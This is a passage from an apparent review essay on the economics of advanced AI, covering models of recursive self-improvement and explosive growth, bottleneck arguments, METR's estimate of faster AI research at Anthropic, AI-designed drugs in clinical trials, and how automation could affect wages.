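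AI researchers could multiply much faster. In several recent models, *A* stands for the efficiency of AI software, so the number of AI researchers is the amount of computing power, *C*, times *A*. Putting C × A in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up even without more chips if λ is greater than β, meaning that doubling the research effort eventually makes the software more than twice as efficient.

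For example, suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite in less than eight years. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. Economists model recursive self-improvement this way, and whether it speeds up or slows down can depend on a fairly small change in β, whose value is uncertain.

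Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and he treats it as a sign that something outside the model would take over first. He also points out that the equation leaves out the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. Suppose each new AI system is twice as good as the last, and building it takes 12 months, then six, then three, and so on. The systems would improve without limit within two years. But if training and testing always take at least three months, engineers can build at most four generations a year. AI could then become at most 16 times better in a year, which would still be extraordinary.

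Counting AI researchers can also overlook differences in their quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Improving only efficiency would let AI do more of the research it can already do, but would not extend it to new tasks.

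AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. If a laboratory added a million automated researchers without adding chips, the main effect might be longer waits to run experiments.

Ideas in the rest of the economy seem to be harder to find than λ > β would require. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ ÷ β, based on American TFP, which means that twice the research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 25 percent. Automating research would therefore not be enough to make technology accelerate by itself. But better technology also raises output, which pays for more machines and more research. In their model, growth accelerates if:

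a + λ ÷ β > 1

If AI does the research but people still do the other work, *a* is about 0.4 and the sum is 0.72, so growth does not take off. If machines do everything, *a* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth takes off only if *a* is above 0.68.

In a review of the literature on full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating the production of goods and services would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the increase, but might not be enough to cause it without automated production. An AI laboratory can therefore make very rapid progress in software while the economy grows only moderately faster.

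### Three drivers of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three possible drivers of faster growth. First, higher output could lead to more new ideas, which would raise output further. Second, the workforce could grow much faster, because companies could add AI workers as fast as they could buy chips, while human populations rarely grow more than a few percent a year. Third, if machines took over most tasks within a decade or two, output could rise enough to make growth explosive during the transition, even if it later slowed.

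The theory behind the first driver fits some of the historical record. Economic growth sped up over thousands of years while better technology supported more people, who had more ideas. It stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, as population growth slowed. In Asterisk's debate, Besiroglu argues that electricity and computers did not make growth speed up again because neither could fully replace workers.

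Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, failures of alignment, slow automation and a preference for goods made by people. They take regulation seriously but doubt that governments could hold growth down for long. Doing so would generally require lasting global cooperation, because every country would have strong reasons to go ahead and training AI keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reply to the idea of a worldwide ban, but it is less convincing about the medical licences and building rules that Andreessen complains of, which have slowed parts of the American economy for decades without international cooperation.

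Erdil and Besiroglu object that critics who point to shortages of land and energy rarely calculate how much growth these shortages would still allow. This objection is often fair, since a shortage that stops growth at 100 times today's output would not prevent a period of very fast growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against too much confidence in that number, because economists have never been able to test their models at growth rates near 30 percent.

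*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed conditions, using a model with two feedback loops. In the first, advances in one kind of research speed up others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips let AI do more research. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

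Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output grows toward infinity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and it starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years should not be read as a forecast. The result does show that growth this fast may not require much automation in the rest of the economy if the links between different kinds of research are strong.

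### Bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones see AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. None of the earlier stages led to explosive growth. They attribute this to Baumol's cost disease, in which slow progress in the things machines cannot do limits growth.

The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, the scarcest thing limits total output, just as extra ovens do little for a bakery that is short of flour.

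Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and AI can do tasks that account for 30 percent of GDP. Output is then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ X + 0.7 ÷ Z)

Suppose output equals 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ *X* + 0.7 ÷ *Z*), where *X* is the amount of work done on the tasks AI can do and *Z* is the amount done on all the others. Both are 1 today, so output is also 1. If AI makes the first group of tasks free and unlimited while *Z* stays at 1, 0.3 ÷ *X* shrinks to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The gain can't exceed 43 percent, however good AI becomes at those tasks. Most of it comes early, since multiplying *X* by ten raises output by 37 percent.

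This calculation assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, *Z* would also rise to 1.43, and output would be about twice its original level. The table shows how the result changes as AI takes over more of the economy.

| Share of GDP automated | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
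|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In the middle column, automating the first 90 percent of the economy multiplies output by ten, and automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by ten again. Because the last few tasks matter so much, anyone who expects AI to do "almost everything" should specify what it will not do. The bottom rows are the least realistic, because machines need energy and materials, which means their work is never completely free or unlimited.

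The elasticity matters just as much. With 30 percent of the economy automated and nobody changing jobs, an elasticity of 0.2 raises output by only 9 percent, while an elasticity of 0.8 more than quadruples it. Nobody can measure the right value yet because the machines that would fill such an economy do not exist.

The gains in every row except the last are one-off, so the growth rate depends on how long automation takes. If automating half the economy makes output four times as large, growth is 15 percent a year when it takes ten years and 2.8 percent when it takes fifty. The economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mainly about this speed. In Clancy's example, drawn from work by Aghion and colleagues, inventors have to complete every one of a long list of tasks. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks and inventors move to the rest, but each task takes 1 percent more work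 than the year before because new ideas are harder to find. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent a year through a century of automation. Explosive growth would require machines to take over tasks much faster or do all of them.

Besiroglu accepts most of this but expects automation to be fast. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, and engineers had to redesign factories around them. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies can buy more computing power much faster than they can train engineers. He thinks that even if AI still could not do a quarter of tasks, having ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling all human labour. Investors also have more reason to automate bottlenecks as they become more expensive. Clancy replies that investors have always had that reason, and growth still did not speed up.

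In 2023, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI can do most or all of what people do, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists still disagreed widely three years later, even when they had incentives to find common ground. It suggests that they start from different beliefs about the world, not only about AI.

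Newer models have also produced conflicting results. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises two that support Clancy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) allow AI to automate both production and research, but with an elasticity below 1, the work that still depends on people slows growth. Jones (2026) also finds that such "weak links" can prevent the acceleration people expect from automation. Davidson and colleagues, however, find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

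*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* gives two reasons to doubt Jones and Tonetti's result. Their model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Jones and Tonetti also chose the model's parameters to fit more than 40 years of data, nearly all from before AI could do much research. Both criticisms are reasonable, but dropping the old data would leave only a few years of evidence, and productivity has not grown unusually fast in those years.

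Epoch AI's own model, GATE, produces much faster growth. In its default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. The default elasticity is about 0.6, only slightly higher than in the table. With that elasticity, automating 30 percent of the economy makes output about 2.5 times as large if everyone moves to other work. Spread over five years, this is 20 percent growth a year. Growth that looks incompatible with bottlenecks can therefore result from assuming that automation takes a few years rather than a few decades.

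### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. They can produce it with an extended version of a standard undergraduate model, because machines that replace labour remove the diminishing returns to capital. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires five things at once:

1. Companies automate work quickly in every part of the economy.
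2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and little of their spending moves to human services, scarce materials or jobs too messy to automate.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms expect enough sales to invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the new wealth.
5. Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The evidence so far is against the first assumption, because only about a tenth of American workers use AI at work every day. The second assumption is the bottleneck argument in different words.

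The third assumption gets less attention from optimists. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, and the machines that replace them don't buy consumer goods. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, leaving a smaller consumer market. Companies might then earn too little from new AI products to keep developing them. This is a real obstacle, but it may not be permanent, because governments could give people money to spend, and the owners of the machines could buy more themselves or invest in building more machines.

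The fifth assumption may be stronger than necessary. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production could raise growth dramatically even without automating research. But that growth depends on cheap machines, and chips and robots may not become cheap enough within 15 years unless AI speeds up research. Over a longer period, the economy might reach that growth without AI speeding up research.

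Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. Amodei says AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 percent, which would make income four to eight times today's level after 15 years. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only about 15 percent a year, close to the top of Amodei's range. The economic model published by Anthropic, Amodei's company, has double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario, at 15 percent a year, according to Korinek and colleagues.

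Moll has bet on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

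The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three other people made similar bets for larger sums. At odds of four to one, the bet favours MacAskill if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. He might want a higher probability before betting, because money would probably be worth less to him in such a rich world. But if he wins, Moll pays a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival, and the charity might need the money badly then.

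The bet will not settle the disagreement with Amodei. Economic growth of 12 percent a year from 2030 to 2033 would show that Amodei was right, but Moll would still win the bet.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Researchers can already measure one part of the feedback loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

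| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the speed-up is not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

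Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The lower figure for all developers is also a reason for caution. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks.

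Even if the estimate is right, a doubling in the speed of progress doesn't mean that progress will keep speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary feedback loop, which many technologies have, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. METR found evidence of a feedback loop at a company whose computing power was still growing. Nobody knows whether the company's progress could keep accelerating with the staff and chips it has now.

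AI research has bottlenecks too. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that research need not speed up as much as code production does, though not all of his colleagues agree. If coding took half of researchers' time and they could not skip any of the other steps, instant coding would at most double their output. They could test more ideas, but their ideas would not necessarily be better.

The link between AI research and GDP is even weaker. METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers, such as those in benchmarks. Models can improve twice as fast on these tasks without becoming much more useful to an ordinary business such as a bakery. American labour productivity grew no faster than usual in the year Anthropic's progress sped up.

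Faster research may also have little effect on growth because companies take time to use what researchers produce. In the earlier example, automating 30 percent of the economy raises output by 43 percent. Suppose faster research cuts the time AI needs to become capable of those tasks from ten years to five. If companies adopt it as soon as it is ready, the extra growth rises from 3.6 to 7.4 percent a year. If they still need ten years to retrain staff and rewrite contracts, it stays at 3.6 percent.

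The effect of faster research on growth also depends on what the better models can do. Once AI writes code almost for free, making it better at the same coding adds little to GDP, just as unlimited work on the automated tasks added little more than ten times as much work did. Faster research would raise growth much more if it gave AI abilities it lacks now, such as running a laboratory experiment or repairing a boiler in a cramped cellar.

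## Faster science and medicine

Dario Amodei expects AI to be able to run laboratory experiments, by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that such AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The essay also covers poor countries, democracy and work, but its argument about health is the most detailed.

### Amodei's argument

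Amodei begins by defining "powerful AI" as a system that:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering
- can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing laboratory equipment
- works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks
- runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which can work separately or together

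He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. The 5 to 10 years start when it arrives. He kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about AI's risks.

He then asks how much all this intelligence would help. Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei lists five things that limit the marginal returns to intelligence.

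| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with tests on cells |
| Lack of data | Physicists have too few particle accelerator results to choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Small errors ruin long-range predictions of chaotic systems | Mostly it can't |
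| Human constraints | Clinical trials have to follow the law | Help improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | It can't |

Sceptics of explosive growth make a similar argument about bottlenecks. Amodei differs from them in expecting AI to find ways around many of the limits within a few years. His reasoning about biology has four steps:

1. A few discoveries drive most progress. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and together these account for more than half of all progress.
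2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. With many more talented researchers, they could come at least ten times as fast.
3. Powerful AI would supply the talent.
4. Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress.

He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He applies the same reasoning to the brain and adds that studying artificial neural networks may help explain biological ones, which are harder to experiment on.

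Amodei's guesses about the results include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a drop of at least 95 percent in cancer deaths, and a lifespan of about 150 years. The cancer figure goes beyond his own evidence. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen about 2 percent a year. At that rate, they would fall 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent drop would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem, and that nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within ten years.

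### Could the big discoveries come ten times faster?

Amodei supports the second step by noting that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. But a scientist who makes one major discovery also gets money, equipment and the best students, which make another discovery more likely.

He also argues that scientists could have made some discoveries years earlier. CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, comes from a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. AI that had read every paper might have seen this sooner, but some of the delay was due to a lack of data. Biologists didn't notice until around 2005 that parts of the CRISPR sequences matched the DNA of viruses, and they needed sequenced viruses to make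 that comparison.

Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines is weaker. Their inventor already had the idea but lacked the support of other scientists. More intelligence would have solved that problem only if it had persuaded the sceptics or made the research cheap enough to do without their support.

Even if major discoveries came ten times as fast, biology as a whole might speed up less. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves contribute independently, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, which gives about 28 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If every discovery needs slow follow-up work before it helps anyone, what used to take a year takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 years, so biology moves only 1.8 times as fast and makes 9 to 18 years of progress in the same period. Amodei gets a higher figure because he thinks the rest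 of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, and because his AI would also do much of the follow-up work.

Amodei's forecast partly allows for ideas getting harder to find, since he compares AI with human biologists who would face the same hard problems. But the number of biologists would probably grow. At 4 percent growth a year, they would do about 153 years' worth of research at today's rate over the next 50 years. To match that in five years, AI would have to do about 30 times as much research a year as all biologists do now. Millions of fast copies of an AI might be able to do the thinking, but they would also need about 30 times as many laboratories, technicians and mice, unless they chose experiments much better than people do.

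### AI's mathematical proofs and why medicine is different

AI has come closest to Amodei's definition in mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao described a proof that this can happen without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge produced that proof with a great deal of help from AI. Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the earlier result.

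AI has helped solve other famous problems too. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

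These proofs are good evidence that AI can have the kind of intelligence Amodei described, since his definition includes proving unsolved theorems. They are much weaker evidence of how far that intelligence will speed up medicine, because a computer can check a proof quickly, unlike a medical treatment. OpenAI's account of the local smoothing proof, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dates the proof to 18 October. By the next day, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

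An AI system's mistakes matter less when they can be caught quickly. If only one in 1,000 of its proofs were right, a proof checker could reject the other 999. If only one in 1,000 of its drugs worked, testing 1,000 of them on 71 patients each would take 71,000 patients, and some of the useless drugs would appear to work by chance. Developers can also use a proof checker to train a model on millions of attempts, which they cannot do with clinical trials.

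Mathematicians also start with all the information they need, because their conclusions follow from definitions and axioms. But nobody can work out the cause of Alzheimer's disease from definitions. An essay in ProMarket makes a similar point about drugs: AI can learn the rules of chemistry because people know them, but not the rules of a disease that nobody understands.

Some problems in biology are more like mathematics, in that answers can be tested quickly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers could test its predictions against newly measured ones. It worked so well that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI is most likely to repeat that success on problems with many known answers and a quick way to test new ones.

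### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Investors have put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that use AI to develop drugs, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that have entered human trials, 60 of which have completed Phase 1. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed (IntuitionLabs, *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*, 2026).

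A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. The table includes the most advanced drugs in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* as of 18 November and one earlier-stage drug that PharmaVoice describes.

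| Drug and condition | What AI did | Stage | Patients and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped find a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 | Phase 3, 693 and 1,108 people: about 70% had clear or almost clear skin, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, about 320 patients, since September 2026 | Phase 2a, 71 patients: lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo |
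| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two Phase 3 trials, 786 people planned in each | Main results expected from late 2028 |
| REC-4881, inherited bowel polyps | Found a new use for an existing drug | Phase 1b/2, due to finish in 2027 | Median fall of 43% in polyps over three months |

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda is developing, has the best results. Pharmacally's *Takeda's Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results* reports that only about 30 percent of patients on apremilast, an existing pill, had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a later trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for its closest rival, Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib also had more side effects than placebo, and Takeda reports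 serious medical problems in 3.0 percent of patients on the drug and under 1 percent on placebo.

But zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a target scientists already knew. Nimbus's head of research said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Rentosertib is a much better test of AI, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its results are promising but weak. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 18 patients took the highest dose for 12 weeks and 17 took a placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average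 change in lung capacity was a gain of 11 to 186 mL on the highest dose, and a loss of 116 mL to a gain of 76 mL on the placebo. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 mL for the drug's benefit, so the trial does not rule out that the drug has no benefit.

The drug may also harm the liver. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped taking it because of liver injury or dysfunction, though four of them were also taking an existing drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose completed the treatment. The larger, 52-week Phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer, but its main results are not due until October 2029.

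Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Recursion dropped its lead drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last. Buntz also lists failures at Exscientia and BenevolentAI.

So far AI seems to help most in Phase 1 trials. Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds* cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs historically. But Buntz reports that AI drugs succeed about 40 percent of the time in Phase 2, roughly as often as other drugs. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe, but it will not work if it acts on the wrong part of the disease.

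Better results in Phase 1 do not produce many more approved drugs. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the drugs that pass Phase 2 also pass Phase 3. About 64 of every 1,000 drugs therefore pass all three. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 85 percent would increase that number to 77. Doubling the Phase 2 rate instead would raise it to 127, but AI would have to get better at understanding disease to achieve that.

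### One drug's path from idea to approval

The table below gives illustrative times for a hypothetical lung-scarring pill that takes roughly the same path as rentosertib. In the second column of times, AI speeds up only the choice of target and molecule, as it does now. In the last column, AI also halves the time spent on trial recruitment, trial analysis and FDA review.

| Stage | Without AI | With current AI | With much better AI |
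|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Phase 2 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| FDA review | 1 year | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Total | 10 years | 8.5 years | 5.5 years |

The time spent choosing a target and molecule is the best documented. Insilico Medicine (2026) took about 18 months to do this for rentosertib, and says its projects average 12 to 18 months, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of the field, gives the usual time as 3 to 5 years. *AI Meets IPF*, by the company's researchers, gives 30 months from the start of the project to the first human test, which leaves about a year for safety tests.

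Current AI cuts the total by only 15 percent, because trials take most of the time. Even if AI could choose the target and design the molecule instantly, the pill would still take seven years. Real drugs often take longer than the table shows, up to 15 years according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). This is partly because companies have to raise money and plan between trials. For example, fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's Phase 2a results and the first dose in Phase 3.

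AI could shorten Phase 3 by helping doctors find patients. The rentosertib trial will take about three years, although each patient takes the drug for only one year. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, but even a much smarter AI couldn't shorten the year of treatment if doctors want to know what the drug does over a year.

Amodei's reply is that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. Statisticians need many patients to detect a small benefit and few to detect a large one. A standard approximation, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, is:

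patients in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients normally vary. A trial of a weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug that works five times as well needs only 16.

But a trial that small could miss serious harm. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. With 16 patients on the drug, a side effect that harms almost one person in five could go unnoticed. If none of 3,000 patients had it, doctors could rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. Missing a side effect matters more for healthy people taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's than for people who are dying and have no other treatment.

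Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But those trials were fast partly because the virus was spreading quickly, so researchers soon had enough infections to compare people who got the vaccine with those who didn't. In a trial of a pill to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers might have to wait years for enough people to get the disease. Amodei hopes that AI will help scientists find early signs, such as chemicals in the blood, that predict who will get ill. Researchers could then measure those signs instead of waiting for the disease, but they would first have to confirm that changing the signs prevents it.

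AI could also help companies test many drugs at once. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's Phase 3 would need 32,000 patients, which is feasible for a common disease and very hard for a rare one. But researchers who run trials side by side can't use the results of one to design the drug for the next. Amodei thinks they will need "a few tries", and that each could take about a year from start to finish. At that pace, researchers could complete ten tries in ten years, but they could complete only one if each took 5.5 years, as in the last column of the table.

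## Who would receive the new wealth

A new pill for scarred lungs helps only patients who can pay for it, or whose insurer or government pays. Most adults live mainly on their wages, so their share of the gains from AI depends first on what happens to wages. In economic theory, wages can fall even while output rises very fast.

### Why wages can fall while output soars

If a robot could do everything a baker does, just as well, and rented for $6 an hour, a baker who used to earn $25 an hour could earn at most $6, because no bakery would pay more for the same work. If the rent fell to $3, the baker's wage would fall with it. The same cheap robots would also let the country produce far more bread, because bakeries could add robots much faster than they could train people.

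These figures overstate the baker's loss, because robots also make bread and most other goods cheaper. But robots don't make land cheaper, so on $3 an hour the baker might be able to buy plenty of bread but not a home.

If people are still necessary for some tasks, automation can both raise and lower wages. It makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work only people can do, but it also displaces workers, who then compete for that work. In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), which effect is stronger depends on the number of machines per worker.

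A hypothetical economy has 1,000 machines, 100 workers and 100 equally important tasks. A machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do.

- If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 20 machines, and each of the others gets two workers. Workers are scarce and earn far more than a machine does.
- If machines can do 90 tasks, each gets 11 machines, and each of the other ten gets ten workers. A worker now earns only slightly more than a machine.
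- If machines can do 95 tasks, the last five would get 20 workers each, which is more than they need. Some workers go back to doing the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

With 10,000 machines, wages would not fall that far until machines could do more than 99 of the tasks. Building more machines therefore helps workers as long as some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

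| Scenario | How automation proceeds | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
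| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always need people | Speeds up early | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After a collapse, wages stay at the machine's level unless something makes labour scarce again or technology makes both people and machines more productive. Wages can rise for a long time before they collapse. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

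Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10 percent of output to their model, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual, because the shortage limits how many machines people can build. Automated research improves the outlook by raising the returns to everything, including labour. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything.

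Economists disagree about how likely labour's share of income is to fall to zero. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that this can happen only if machines become perfect replacements for people in every task, or if capital accumulates forever without its return falling too low to reward saving. The essay considers the second assumption extreme, and even then workers would still earn an hourly wage. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* predicts that the labour share will eventually approach zero, and adds that a few highly paid entertainers could keep it above zero without helping anyone else.

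### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues study a period in which people still do most of the work. Their model for the Anthropic Institute divides American workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as electricians and care workers, do work that AI does not directly affect in the model. Workers displaced from cognitive jobs have to look for jobs in the other group, which takes time, so unemployment rises.

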